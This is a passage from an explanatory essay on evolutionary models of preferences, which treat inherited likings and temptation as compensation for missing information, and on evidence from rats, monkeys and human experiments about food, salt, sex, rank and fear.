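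### The same estimate, right about the hunt and wrong about the steak

In one of the paper's examples, turning down an option always leads to success with probability 1/2, but the individual's signal of that probability is a random number between 0 and 1. The individual observes *p*₁ and *p*₂ exactly. The hunt's *p*₁ is equally likely to be anywhere from 1/8 to 1, and the steak's *p*₂ anywhere from 3/8 to 3/4. Both average 9/16, so accepting is slightly better on average than turning down the option in either situation.

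Suppose the individual estimates that accepting would lower its chance of success by 1/4. The random number is then *p* + 1/4, and since it can't exceed 1, *p* can't exceed 3/4. For the hunt, *p*₁ must lie between 1/8 and 3/4 and averages 7/16, so hunting really is worse, by 1/16. For the steak, *p*₂ must lie between 3/8 and 3/4 and averages 9/16, so eating is actually better, by 1/16.

The same reasoning gives the best push, *k*. An undecided individual has an estimate of −*k*, so *p* can't exceed 1 − *k*, and the two actions are equally good when *p* averages 1/2:

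- For the hunt, (1/8 + 1 − *k*)/2 = 1/2, so *k* = 1/8.
- For the visible steak, (3/8 + 1 − *k*)/2 = 1/2, so *k* = 3/8.

The liking *y* is therefore 1/8. Since *y* − *z* must equal 3/8, *z* is −1/4.

The table shows the resulting success rates if the two situations are equally common.

| | Hunt | Visible steak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liking | 59.9% | 54.7% | 57.3% |
| Best single liking (0.27) | 59.9% | 56.4% | 58.1% |
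| *y* = 1/8 and *z* = −1/4 | 60.3% | 56.6% | 58.4% |

The best single level of liking is too strong for the hunt and too weak for the steak. Adding *z* raises the average success rate by only 0.3 percentage points, but if a single mutation produced the whole change, the share of carriers in a large population could still grow from 1% to 50% in about 850 generations.

The individual observes both *p*₁ and *p*₂ exactly, but it is better informed about the hunt in the sense that *p*₁ varies more, so observing it adds more to what selection could have built in. If the individual knew nothing about either option, a single strong liking could serve for both. Samuelson and Swinkels show in another example that, as signals about the hunt improve, the best *y* falls and *z* becomes negative to maintain the push towards the visible steak.

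The pattern reverses for options that are slightly bad on average. If *p*₁ ranges from 0 to 7/8 and *p*₂ from 1/4 to 5/8, the best *y* is −1/8 and the best *z* is +1/4. Refusing the visible option then feels good, just as it might feel good to turn away from rotten meat.

### When better information needs a stronger push

Poorer information doesn't always call for a stronger push. Another example adds a visible steak to the previous section's hunt, which usually yields little but occasionally yields a lot. The best liking for that hunt is about −0.06. The steak's *p*₂ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1/2, the same range as the individual's random signal about refusing.

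When the individual is undecided about the steak, *p*₂ averages 1/4, the same as the chance of success from refusing. The steak therefore needs no push in either direction, and *y* − *z* is zero. The best *z* is also about −0.06, which cancels the dislike that *y* would otherwise add to eating the steak. The hunt does need a push, even though the individual is better informed about it, in the sense that *p*₁ varies more than *p*₂.

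Samuelson and Swinkels still expect *z* to be negative more often than positive for attractive goods. They think people are generally better at judging how to get food than the value of eating it, and that food is more often in view when the decision is whether to eat. Selection also shapes which things catch people's attention, and a feeling triggered by the sight of something is most useful where judgement is poorest. These arguments are plausible, but Samuelson and Swinkels don't measure how accurately people judge in either kind of decision.

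### Temptation and impatience

A negative *z* works like temptation. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of putting cashews away before dinner. People would most like no cashews in sight, but once the bowl is on the table, they would rather eat the nuts than look at them and abstain.

This resembles *present bias*, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens immediately. Present bias could even produce the same choices at the table. Suppose an individual has a liking of 1/8 and no *z*, but counts everything after the present at a third of its value. The pleasure of eating a visible steak is immediate and its effects on survival come later, so the liking counts three times as much relative to those effects, and the push becomes 3/8. If the individual has to hunt first, both come later, so the push stays at 1/8. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that present bias may itself have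 evolved because it gives people's beliefs more influence over hunting than over eating.

The two explanations differ in what people would do beforehand to avoid the steak.

| Expected loss from eating | Steak in the freezer | Steak on the table | With *z* = −1/4, would pay to avoid seeing it | With present bias, would pay to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1/8 | Eats | Eats | No | No |
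| Between 1/8 and 3/8 | Doesn't eat | Eats | Yes | Yes |
| More than 3/8 | Doesn't eat | Doesn't eat | Yes | No |

In the last row, a present-biased person has no reason to avoid a steak they know they won't eat. Someone with a negative *z* would give up as much as 1/4 to avoid seeing it, because refusing it would make them feel worse. Hiding the steak helps that person even if they could eat it as soon as they saw it. But removing an option helps them only if it makes the option less noticeable. Ulysses could still hear the sirens when he was tied to the mast, so Samuelson and Swinkels conclude that he either had present bias or found the song less painful because he knew he couldn't follow it.

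Avoiding the steak can also defeat the purpose of *z*. In the middle row, selection has made refusal unpleasant so that the individual will eat, but an individual with foresight stays away instead. The calculation of the best *z* leaves this out because it assumes chance decides which situation the individual meets.

### Theories that start from temptation

Economists usually take temptation as given. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe a person who chooses a menu in the morning and a meal from it at lunchtime. The value of a menu is

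max[*u*(*x*) + *v*(*x*)] − max *v*(*x*),

where each maximum is over all the meals on the menu. Here *u* is how good a meal would be if it were the only one available, and *v* is how tempting it is. If a hamburger has a *v* that is 1/4 higher than a salad's, choosing the salad from a menu with both is worth 1/4 less than having the salad alone.

That is the effect of a *z* of −1/4. With two options and a negative *z*, Samuelson and Swinkels's utility function is a special case of Gul and Pesendorfer's. Gul and Pesendorfer rule out a positive *z* by assuming that an unchosen option can never make a person better off. Their formula describes how temptation affects choices, and the evolutionary model adds a reason for temptation to exist and a prediction of how strong it should be.

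They also assume that only the most tempting option on a menu matters. Samuelson and Swinkels's model has only one visible option, so it can't show whether temptations add up. To test this, Merone, Suchy and Toussaert registered a field study in which people rank seven menus (*Multidimensional Temptation*, 2025).

### What people pay when food is in view

Seeing the real thing makes people want it more. Bushong, King and colleagues (2010), in *Pavlovian Processes in Consumer Choice*, asked people to bid for items shown as text, as pictures or as the actual objects. Bids were 40–61% higher for the actual objects. This fits the idea that seeing an option pushes us more strongly towards it, but it doesn't show whether having the item feels better or going without it feels worse.

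An option can influence people even when they don't choose it. Scientist Live's *Healthy food, unhealthy choices* describes experiments in which adding a healthy item to a menu, such as a side salad, drew people's attention to the least healthy item. The researchers' explanation was that merely seeing the salad partly satisfied people's wish to eat well.

In *Quantifying the subjective cost of self-control in humans*, Raio and Glimcher (2021) gave hungry dieters $10 and asked how much they would pay to spend 30 minutes with a less tempting snack instead of a tempting one. One group of 32 dieters bid $1.57 on average, and 22% ate the tempting snack when they were left with it. Another 34 dieters, who would lose $15 if they ate it, bid $2.85 on average, and none of them ate it.

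The second group seems to have paid to avoid a temptation they would have resisted, but they may not have been sure they would resist it. If they thought they had about a one in twelve chance of giving in, with $15 at stake, avoiding the temptation would be worth $1.25 to them, which is nearly the whole difference between the groups. In a later study, dieters bid an average of $1.16 to avoid snacks that hardly tempted them, compared with $4.96 for the most tempting, so part of the bids may have had little to do with temptation.

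Raio and Glimcher also found that dieters bid more, $3.38 on average, after holding an arm in ice water to induce stress. A further study, which combined the ice water with the $15 penalty, found no effect of stress beyond that of the penalty, but the ice water did not raise the dieters' levels of a stress hormone in that study.

Toussaert (*Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, 2018) dealt with the uncertainty by asking people what they expected to happen. For most of an hour, 120 people watched changing numbers on a screen and earned $2 each time they correctly reported the latest one. They could give up part of their pay to read a sensational true story by someone in the room. Beforehand, they ranked three arrangements: no access to the story, a choice of whether to read it, and guaranteed access with lower pay.

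Of the 120 participants, 43 (36%) ranked no access first and free choice second. Nearly all of these 43 predicted that people with their ranking would resist the story. Only 2.5% of participants ranked no access first and the other two options equal, as standard present bias implies for people who expect to give in. Toussaert then gave many participants a free choice regardless of what they had asked for. Of the 43, 27 were given the choice, and only one of those 27 read the story, compared with a quarter of the other participants who had a choice.

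This is better evidence that people dislike temptations they expect to resist, though the dislike was mild. Only 25 of the 43 would give up any money or time to replace the free choice with no access, and the average sacrifice was worth about 14 cents. Toussaert also cites an experiment in which 59% of people wanted to restrict their future choices when it was free, but almost nobody did when it cost 25 cents. Another experiment, on work contracts, found no wish for restrictions.

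People may also welcome restrictions that others impose on them. Krawczyk and Woźny, in *An experiment on temptation and attitude towards paternalism*, offered 199 people in Warsaw a free lunch of a burger or turkey. About a fifth committed to a dish for a later session. These people tended to give larger rewards to someone who restricted their menu that day than to someone who let them choose. A present-biased person should resent losing a burger they want now, so Krawczyk and Woźny take this as support for the idea that people dislike having to resist temptation. The evidence is weaker than Toussaert's, because some participants chose to restrict menus to the burger, the more tempting dish.

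Resisting may be unpleasant simply because it takes mental effort. In Toussaert's experiment, 52% of people without access to the story answered every prompt correctly, compared with 32% of those who had a choice. The gap was only marginally significant after adjusting for people's preferences, but it suggests that ignoring the story took some attention. Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2013) used brain-imaging studies to link self-control to how the brain registers mental effort in *Neural and Behavioral Evidence for an Intrinsic Cost of Self-Control*. If effort is the whole explanation, refusing a steak should feel no worse than ignoring anything else equally distracting. Samuelson and Swinkels's account predicts that it will feel worse if people's ancestors were especially bad at judging when they could safely go without food.

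## What happens when the individual learns the facts or the world changes?

The likings described so far make up for facts the individual doesn't know, and they suit a world where those facts stay true. But the individual may learn the facts, or the world may change so that they are no longer true.

Rayo and Robson don't work out either case, but their formula shows what would happen to the animal that puts on fat for the winter. The inherited information, *s*, pointed to 10 kilos. The animal knew only its local clue, *t*, which pointed to 5, but it felt a discomfort of 4(*x* − 10)² at *x* kilos, so it stopped at 9, the best choice.

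### Counting the same information twice

Suppose the animal also learns *s*, as a person might by reading about thousands of past winters. It now correctly expects to need 9 kilos. Without the discomfort, it would stop there. But if it still feels the discomfort, it maximises

−(*x* − 9)² − 4(*x* − 10)²

and stops at 9.8. It has counted *s* twice, once in its estimate and once in its liking.

Its choice now gives *s* a weight of 96% instead of 80%, and *t* 4% instead of 20%. The expected squared error rises from 0.8 to 0.96² × 1 + 0.04² × 4, or about 0.93, so learning something true has made the animal's choices worse.

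Double counting does modest harm. In this model, it multiplies the expected squared error by 1 + λ(1 − λ), where λ is the proper weight on *s*. The increase is 16% here and at most 25% for any λ. An animal with neither the liking nor the inherited information does far worse than one that double counts, with an expected squared error of 4.

An old liking causes more avoidable error when the individual's local information improves. Suppose a perfect forecast tells the animal exactly how much fat it will need. Without the liking, the animal would make no error, but with it, the animal moves only a fifth of the way from 10 kilos to the right amount, and its expected squared error is 0.64. That is only a fifth less than the original 0.8, because the liking is still as strong as it was when the animal had to guess.

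### When the regularity stops holding

Now suppose that winters become milder and the animal needs *d* kilos less. (Here *d* no longer stands for the average estimate, as it did in an earlier section.) The local clue, *t*, is still right on average, but *s* hasn't changed, so the animal puts on 0.8*d* kilos too many on average. By the same formula, its expected squared error becomes 0.8 + 0.64*d*².

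| Shift in what the animal needs (kilos) | Liking and the usual local clue | Local clue alone, no liking | Liking and a perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 4 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1.44 | 4 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 3.36 | 4 | 3.20 |
| 3 | 6.56 | 4 | 6.40 |
| 5 | 16.80 | 4 | 16.64 |

The liking remains useful after small changes, but it becomes worse than ignoring *s* once *d* exceeds √5, or about 2.24 kilos, which is also the typical size of the difference between the two clues before the change. A large shift does much more harm than double counting, and the last column shows that knowledge barely reduces that harm. After a shift of 3 kilos, an animal that knows exactly what it needs still has an expected squared error of 6.40.

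Rayo and Robson accept that in modern conditions likings may no longer lead to the best choices for fitness, and they single out contraception. The abstract of their 2014 revision lists biased choices in modern times among the model's testable implications.

### Why knowledge leaves a liking in place

The discomfort is part of what the animal is trying to minimise, and it depends on how far *x* is from 10, whatever the animal believes about the winter. The forecast would correct a mere belief that the animal needed 10 kilos, but no fact about the winter can remove the discomfort. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, people also value what they like as an end, so someone who is certain that accepting an option makes no difference to their success will still accept it if they like it.

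That is an assumption, and real likings might be easier to revise. *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* presents a rival view, that the pleasure of a taste is a quick first estimate of what the food is worth. If so, a taste that never leads to the usual benefit should gradually lose its appeal. Contraception and calorie-free sweeteners offer a rough test, because each separates something people like from the result that explains why the liking evolved.

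A man who has had a vasectomy knows that sex is very unlikely to lead to children. Schmalbrock, Nöckel and colleagues (2026), in *Various dimensions of sexual self‐concept in middle‐aged men after vasectomy*, compared 1,140 German men aged about 50, half of whom had had the operation, on average eight and a half years earlier. Of the men with vasectomies, 75% called sex important or very important, compared with 69% of the others, and 78% had sex with their partner at least once a month, compared with 68%. The operation probably doesn't explain these differences, since men who value sex more may be more likely to choose a vasectomy. Many of the other men were probably having sex with little prospect of children too. But if the desire of the men with vasectomies had depended on expecting children, it should have faded after so many years, and there is no sign that it had.

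Sweeteners are a harder case because the body can tell them from sugar. According to the review *Sweet Taste Is Complex*, mice offered sugar and an equally sweet sweetener come to prefer the sugar within 48 hours. Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022), in *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, traced this preference to gut cells that respond differently to the two. When researchers silenced the nerve pathway from the gut, mice no longer learned to prefer sugar, but sweetness still attracted them. Experience therefore makes sugar more appealing, but the attraction to sweetness has a separate basis in the brain.

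In the most direct human test, a calorie-free soft drink did not lose its appeal, though the researchers had expected it to. Griffioen-Roose, Smeets and colleagues (2013), in *Effect of Replacing Sugar with Non-Caloric Sweeteners in Beverages*, gave 40 young adults ten breakfast servings each of a sugared drink and a matching drink with sweetener. The drinks had different coloured labels, but nobody told the participants how they differed. People preferred the sugared versions from the start, and that preference did not grow significantly.

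Griffioen-Roose and colleagues acknowledge that ten breakfasts may be too few to undo a lifetime in which sweetness usually came with energy. Longer studies had similar results, though they are less direct evidence. *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* (Kowalczyk and Tworowska, 2026) describes a trial that assigned 203 children to a daily drink with either sugar or sweetener for 18 months. The children rated the sugared drink only slightly higher. *Effects of Non-Nutritive Sweeteners and Sweet Taste Exposure on Weight Management* (Čad, Appleton and colleagues, 2026) reviews a trial in which six months on a sweeter or less sweet diet did not change how much adults liked sweetness. One of that review's authors works for the food company Cargill. People in all these studies could still get sugar from other foods, so sweetness still sometimes came with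 energy.

The energy in food may affect how much people eat without affecting how much they like the taste. In *Postingestive reward acts through behavioral reinforcement and is conserved in obesity*, 52 volunteers ate more of a yoghurt when its flavour came with extra energy, but did not rate it as more pleasant. Experience can clearly change which sweet food people or animals choose, but there is much less evidence that it can remove the liking for sweetness itself.

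### When to treat a feeling as evidence

If likings store information about the past, a person might be able to recover it by paying attention to them. When a gut feeling conflicts with careful reasoning, Samuelson and Swinkels advise asking how much weight the feeling deserves instead of dismissing it. They suggest that a pregnant woman who craves pickles and ice cream should become more confident that these foods are good for the baby, even if she doesn't know why. Someone who feels uneasy about a business deal should also take the unease seriously, because deciding whom to trust mattered greatly in human evolution. But people should resist the urge to put on 20 pounds of fat before winter, since the odds of starving have changed.

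The advice is sound in principle, but in Samuelson and Swinkels's model, a liking shows that the individual tends to undervalue an option in close decisions, not that the option is usually good. Suppose that, on average, accepting something lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points but the individual expects a loss of 40, and that each one-point rise in its estimate corresponds to a half-point rise in the actual effect. When the individual expects a loss of 20 points, accepting actually makes no difference. The best liking is therefore 0.2, enough to offset that expected loss, even though accepting does harm on average. The strength of a feeling is also ambiguous, because it can reflect either a good's value or people's ignorance about it.

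Pregnancy cravings are a weak example for another reason. Our distant ancestors didn't eat ice cream, so a craving for it must be a response to something more general, such as sweetness or fat, which used to be scarce and is now plentiful. Samuelson and Swinkels give no evidence that women who follow their cravings have healthier babies. Pregnant women's aversions to foods that contain toxins are a more convincing example.

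Unease about a deal is a different kind of evidence. People feel uneasy about some deals and not others, so the feeling must be responding to something in the situation. How much it reveals depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose that one deal in ten is dishonest, and that a person feels uneasy about 60% of dishonest deals and 20% of honest ones. Unease then raises the chance of dishonesty from 10% to 25%. That justifies checking the contract, though the deal is still probably honest. If the person feels equally uneasy about honest and dishonest strangers with unfamiliar accents, that unease is not evidence that any of them is dishonest.

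Treating a feeling as evidence also brings back the problem of double counting. An animal that could reflect on its own feelings might notice that its discomfort disappears at 10 kilos, infer that *s* is 10 and raise its estimate from 5 to 9. If it then chose by its overall desire, it would count the discomfort twice and stop at 9.8. Samuelson and Swinkels come close to this point in a footnote, saying that people's ancestors probably didn't systematically draw conclusions from their emotions. The strength of human likings therefore suits people who don't draw such conclusions. Someone who has already used a craving to revise their estimate of what is good for the baby should, as far as possible, ignore the craving when acting on that estimate.

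How much a person should discount a feeling after the world changes depends on how large the change is and how well they understand it. Suppose the animal suspects that winters have changed but doesn't know in which direction, and suppose the shift has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2.24 kilos. The error variance of *s* rises from 1 to 6, so the proper weight on *s* falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The best choice is 7 kilos, about halfway between following the original liking and ignoring it. People can discount the urge to store fat more heavily than the animal should, because they know that food has become more reliable.

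### Whether to endorse an evolved desire

Even good evidence about what an action leads to doesn't settle whether the result is worth wanting, and Samuelson and Swinkels treat these as separate questions. People can agree that starvation is bad and still resist the urge to put on fat, because they no longer need the fat. The urge for sex clearly evolved because sex produces children, but people may not want children. Samuelson and Swinkels therefore see no need to conclude that sex must be good for people because it is fun.

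The fact that a desire evolved is not a reason to endorse it. It shows that the desire helped people's ancestors leave descendants, which matters only to someone who already wants descendants or something else the desire promotes. The principal-agent analogy can mislead here. A manager who ignores a contract lets down the owner who wrote it, but nobody designed people's desires, so a couple who use contraception aren't letting anyone down.

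Selection would have favoured a liking for sweetness as long as sugar helped people to reproduce, whether or not sweetness was also worth having for its own sake. So the liking is not evidence that sweetness has value of that kind. This is a problem for the view that likings detect what is valuable, much as eyes detect light.

The same history is no reason to abandon a desire. Parents' love for their children probably evolved because it helped those children survive, but learning this gives a parent no reason to think the child matters less. Enjoyment also gives people a reason to want sex with contraception or a drink without calories. The errors in the winter example measure only lost fitness. If the discomfort is a real feeling, a creature that cares about its own comfort could know that 9 kilos is best for its fitness and still reasonably choose 9.8.

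## What evidence from animals and people supports the account?

The explanation based on missing information makes three claims that experiments can test separately. Creatures value goods such as food, sex and status partly for their own sake. They inherit these likings instead of learning them. The likings are stronger where individuals know less about how a good affects their fitness. Evidence for one claim needn't support the others. A dog may come to love the rattle of its food tin for its own sake without having inherited that liking. A rat may inherit a liking for sugar whose strength depends only on how much energy sugar supplies.

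### How to tell an inherited liking from a learned one

Removing a good's usual benefit, as contraception and calorie-free sweeteners do, helps to show whether a creature values the good directly.

A related method, *outcome devaluation*, tests whether an animal acts to get a particular outcome. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less attractive, for example by making the rat ill after it eats some, and lets it press the lever again. The lever now delivers nothing, so new rewards can't explain any change in the rat's behavior. If the rat presses less than before, it was pressing to get the food.

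Animals can acquire new likings, so neither method shows that a liking is inherited. Sclafani (2016), in *Ingestive Classics*, describes a 1968 experiment in which Garvin Holman gave hungry rats a flavoured drink without calories, then immediately put liquid food into their stomachs through a tube. The rats came to prefer that flavour, though they had never tasted the food.

A better test of whether a liking is inherited is how an animal responds when it first encounters or first needs something, before it could have felt the benefit. This test has limits too. Adult rats have all tasted sweetness already, because their mothers' milk contains sugar. And some inherited likings, such as sexual desire, appear only as the animal matures.

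### Sweetness without energy

In 1950, Sheffield and Roby reported that hungry rats preferred saccharin solution to water and learned to work for it. Saccharin tastes sweet but passes through the body chemically unchanged, and the rats kept working for it even though it brought no food. This challenged the view, held by many psychologists at the time, that rewards worked by reducing a bodily need.

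The solution also contained water, which might have been the real reward. Later researchers mixed saccharin with clay to make dry pellets, and rats were still running down a runway for them after 250 trials. In another experiment, rats were given saccharin for 165 days in a row without losing their preference for it. If they had learned as pups that sweetness means energy, so much sweetness without energy should have weakened the association. The liking for sweetness is therefore probably inherited, though the evidence is indirect.

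A later study showed that sweet taste alone is a weak reward. In *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food*, Beeler, McCutcheon and colleagues (2012) found that animals preferred a sweet taste without nutrition and consumed more because of it. But over time they worked harder only for sugar. This fits the finding in the previous section that sugar gains some of its appeal from its effects in the gut.

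### The first time a rat needs salt

Salt allows a cleaner test. Laboratory food contains plenty of sodium, so laboratory animals have almost never been short of it, as *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* points out. Experimenters can therefore create the need for the first time and observe how the animals respond.

*George Wolf and Innate Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite* (Spector, 2015) describes three experiments that Wolf brought together in 1969. In the first, sodium-deficient rats tasted a pure salt solution for the first time and licked it vigorously within seconds, even at a concentration that rats normally avoid. They also drank sodium bicarbonate eagerly, but hardly touched potassium chloride or calcium chloride. Rats that weren't deficient drank little salt. Salt can't correct a deficiency within seconds, so the deficient rats couldn't have learned to drink it from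 its effects.

In the second experiment, rats learned to press a bar for water. The experimenters then depleted them of sodium and made the bar deliver small amounts of salt solution. The rats pressed at very high rates, and the more sodium they had lost, the more they pressed. Within ten minutes they were pressing more than other rats, long before they had swallowed enough salt to make up the loss. Because they worked to get salt, the appetite is more than a licking reflex.

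In the third and most revealing experiment, thirsty rats pressed a lever for a drink. Some got a sodium solution, and others got plain water or a solution of potassium or calcium. The experimenters then depleted all the rats of sodium, let them drink as much water as they wanted and tested them with a lever that delivered nothing. Rats that had previously received sodium pressed two to three times as often as the others. These rats had learned how to get sodium before they needed it, and they used that knowledge the first time they needed sodium.

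*A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats* reports a similar result with places. Rats drank salt solution in one compartment and water in another on alternate days. When both compartments were empty, sodium-deprived rats preferred the one where they had found salt, and the other rats preferred the one where they had found water. When the two groups swapped conditions, their preferences reversed.

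A new need can even attract an animal to something it has learned to avoid. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, taught rats that a lever signalled a squirt of disgustingly salty water into the mouth, and the rats learned to keep away from the lever. The first time they were short of sodium, they approached the lever and nibbled it, even though they had never found the salt pleasant. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, dopamine neurons, which respond to rewards, became less active than usual when rats with enough sodium tasted salt. When the rats were short of sodium, the same taste produced a larger burst of activity than sugar had in earlier tests.

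These results match the models' division between what is learned and what is not. Rats learn where to find salt, but they don't seem to have to learn to value it when they are short of salt.

The taste of salt also matters apart from what salt does for the body. Rowland (2023), in *Neurobehavioral Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite*, reviews an experiment in which salt-depleted rats received enough salt to replace what they had lost, either by mouth or directly into the stomach. When the experimenters later offered them more, rats that had tasted the first dose drank about 2 millilitres. Rats that had received it in the stomach drank about 3 when tested within four hours, and rats that had received none drank 5. The stomach dose became about as satisfying as the tasted one only after 16 hours.

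Rats can also take far more salt than they need. In another experiment that Rowland describes, rats lost about 1.5 milliequivalents of sodium in a day and then drank 3.5 in three hours. But rats depleted in similar ways took only roughly what they had lost when the solution tasted slightly unpleasant or they had to work for it.

The rats' appetite for salt may not be inherited. Spector concedes that they had probably tasted salt in their food, though never as a pure solution or as a cure for deficiency. *Aldosterone-elicited sodium appetite* gives a stronger reason for doubt. Injecting aldosterone, a hormone that rises when the body is short of sodium, normally makes rats drink more salt solution. It didn't have this effect on rats that had had salt solution in their cages since birth, unless they had first spent some time without it. Ordinary rats may therefore learn to connect the hormone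 with salt from small shortages early in life.

The evidence on humans is also weaker. *The Sodium Priority Hypothesis* notes that there are fewer experiments on people that could establish cause and effect. It also notes that the Yanomami of the Amazon added no salt to their food and kept their sodium in balance through strong hormonal responses. Rats' liking for salt is still the best evidence of an inherited liking, although it may need some early experience to develop normally.

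### Sex that can't produce offspring

In 1951, Sheffield, Wulff and Backer applied the same reasoning to sex. They let sexually inexperienced male rats run to a receptive female and begin to copulate, but separated the pair before the male ejaculated. The males learned to run to the female faster, even though these encounters couldn't produce offspring. They had never ejaculated, so they couldn't have learned to value copulation as a step towards it. In a maze experiment ten years later, male rats didn't clearly prefer an intact female to one whose vagina had been closed, so even mounting seems to have some value of its own.

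Sex can also compete with food. In *Male rats prefer sex to food after 6 days of food deprivation*, Sachs and Marsan kept 30 males without food for up to six days, then offered them food and a receptive female together. Of the 25 that ejaculated twice within half an hour, 21 put off eating until after they had ejaculated. In *Sexual reinforcement in the female rat*, by Matthews, Grigore and colleagues, females worked for access to males. They earned about three times as many encounters per session after several changes to the procedure, including the addition of a second male.

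Rats almost certainly don't know that sex leads to offspring, so it is hard to see how they could value it only as a means. How much of that value they inherit is less clear. *Haloperidol challenge during copulation prevents subsequent increase in male sexual motivation* (2000) reports that males become more motivated after sexual experience, and that a drug that blocks dopamine receptors prevented this increase. Learning therefore adds to the attraction, but the inexperienced males in the 1951 experiment must have found something rewarding in copulation to begin with.

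### Paying to see rank, and paying to have it

In *Monkeys Pay Per View*, Deaner, Khera and Platt (2005) gave thirsty male rhesus macaques a choice between two targets on a screen. Looking at one brought fruit juice, and looking at the other brought juice and a brief picture, usually of a monkey they knew. By varying the amounts of juice, the researchers measured how much each kind of picture was worth to the monkeys.

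All four male monkeys gave up some juice to see the faces of high-ranking monkeys or the hindquarters of females, but needed extra juice to choose the faces of low-ranking monkeys. The difference was small, about 10% of the average amount of juice, but Deaner and colleagues estimated that the monkeys would notice an equal difference in juice alone about 70% of the time.

The experiment shows that macaques value looking at pictures of high-ranking monkeys, which is different from wanting high rank. Deaner and colleagues think the macaques value these pictures because powerful males strongly affect what happens to other monkeys, so watching them is useful. The experiment also can't show that the interest is inherited, because all the monkeys grew up in social groups and had learned who outranked whom.

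Later work suggests that genes play a part and that the result isn't universal. In *Serotonin Transporter Genotype Modulates Social Reward and Punishment in Rhesus Macaques*, Platt (2009) compared monkeys with different versions of a gene that affects the brain chemical serotonin. Those with two long copies gave up juice to see high-ranking males, while those with one short and one long copy would look at them only in return for juice. Sounds may matter less than sights, since macaques in a similar experiment wouldn't give up a large juice reward to hear other monkeys' calls.

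Experiments on people come closer to measuring a desire for rank itself. Huberman, Loch and Önçüler published the best-known one in *Status as a Valued Resource* (2004). In an earlier version with American students, each member of a group of four received 30 cards and decided how many to use in a first-round draw. Using more cards improved a player's chance of winning that round. The winner then entered a lottery for $20, with a chance of winning equal to the share of the 30 cards they had kept.

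In one condition, Huberman and colleagues also announced the first-round winner and encouraged the others to congratulate them.

| | No applause | Applause |
|---|---|---|
| Cards spent by men | 16.68 | 19.70 |
| Cards spent by women | 15.31 | 15.25 |
| Cards spent by everyone | 16.09 | 17.72 |

If all four players spend the average number of cards, the extra spending lowers the group's expected winnings from about $9.27 to $8.19, a loss of 27 cents per player. Only the men spent more for applause, and with 80 participants, the overall difference was just large enough to be statistically significant. Players who wanted only to maximise their average winnings would each have spent about 13 cards, so people overspent even without applause. They may have enjoyed winning in private, or misjudged the game. Encouraging applause may also have suggested that the experimenters wanted people to care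 about winning.

Nieboer (2022), in *Positional enhancement in effort-based social comparisons*, tried to avoid giving that impression. In ten rounds of a decoding task, 477 people in London earned a flat £1 per round and saw their scores next to those of two others. The instructions did not mention rank. In most sessions, people could spend some of their pay to raise their displayed score, for no material benefit. Between 39% and 71% did so at least once, depending on the version of the experiment. Showing people's first names made no clear difference.

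The desire to outrank others seems to have driven much of this spending, since people who could see that they were behind spent more. But the share of people who paid fell with practice, from about 32% in each of the first two rounds to 15–20% in the later ones. Rank often brings money, allies or partners in ordinary life, so some people may have been competing out of habit until they noticed that it was pointless here. Those who kept paying are better evidence of a direct liking for rank, though none of this shows that people inherit that liking.

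Rayo and Robson sketch an explanation of why people care about what others have, but it fits these results poorly. They suggest that other people's choices reveal useful information about local conditions, so selection makes individuals dislike differing from their neighbours. That explains why someone would want to keep up with the neighbours, but not why they would give something up to be ahead of them.

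### Learning to fear snakes but not flowers

Rayo and Robson also apply this sketch to fear. They cite experiments that Michael Cook and Susan Mineka published in 1989, in which laboratory-reared rhesus monkeys watched videos of another monkey. Editing made the monkey in the videos seem equally frightened of a toy snake and of flowers. Observers that saw it react to the snake became afraid of snakes, but those that saw it react to the flowers did not learn to fear flowers. Similarly, observers learned to fear a toy crocodile but not a toy rabbit. The monkeys evidently inherited a readiness to learn certain fears rather than the fears themselves.

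In Rayo and Robson's model, a first individual chooses an action, such as how far to stay from an object, based on inherited information and its own observation. A second individual sees that choice and makes its own observation. Let *r* be the precision of the inherited information divided by the precision of one individual's observation. The second individual's best choice gives the first one's choice a weight of

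(*r* + 1)/(*r* + 2),

and its own observation the rest. If *r* is 1/4, the weight on the other's choice is 56%, and if *r* is 4, it is 83%. The weight rises because the first individual's choice already includes the inherited information. (A footnote in the 2012 draft describes this ratio as decreasing in *r*, but it increases, as the argument requires.) Rayo and Robson suggest that monkeys copy each other's fear of snakes more readily because natural selection has more precise information about snakes than about flowers.

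The model fits the direction of the result but little else. In the model, the weight on another monkey's choice is always at least a half, so a monkey should learn a lot from seeing another one flee from flowers. Precise inherited information about snakes should also make a monkey avoid them even if it has never seen another monkey do so, yet Rayo and Robson themselves report that monkeys have no inborn fear of snakes.

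An inherited suspicion of snakes would explain the experiments better. Suppose monkeys are born treating a snake as having a 10% chance of being dangerous and a flower a 0.1% chance, and that seeing another monkey's fear multiplies the odds of danger by ten. Their estimate rises to 53% for the snake but only to 1% for the flower. On this reading, the monkeys inherit something more like a belief than a liking.

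### The smell of a compatible partner

The evidence is weaker for the example of immune systems and body odour, which Rayo and Robson use to show that a liking can reflect information nobody has. The example comes from a 1995 study by Claus Wedekind and colleagues, in which 44 male students each wore a T-shirt for two nights. Then 49 female students each smelled six of the shirts, three from men with immune genes similar to their own and three from men with dissimilar ones. Women who weren't taking the contraceptive pill found the smell of the dissimilar men more pleasant, while women on the pill preferred the smell of the similar men. A preference for dissimilar partners could help children resist a wider range of diseases.

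Later studies gave mixed results. In 2020, Jan Havlíček, Jamie Winternitz and Craig Roberts pooled them in a set of meta-analyses and found no significant link between dissimilar immune genes and either preferences for body odour or people's actual choice of partners. The example is therefore poor support for the account, though the model doesn't depend on it. Salt illustrates the same idea much better, because a rat short of sodium seeks salt without knowing anything about sodium balance.

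### Does ignorance make a liking stronger?

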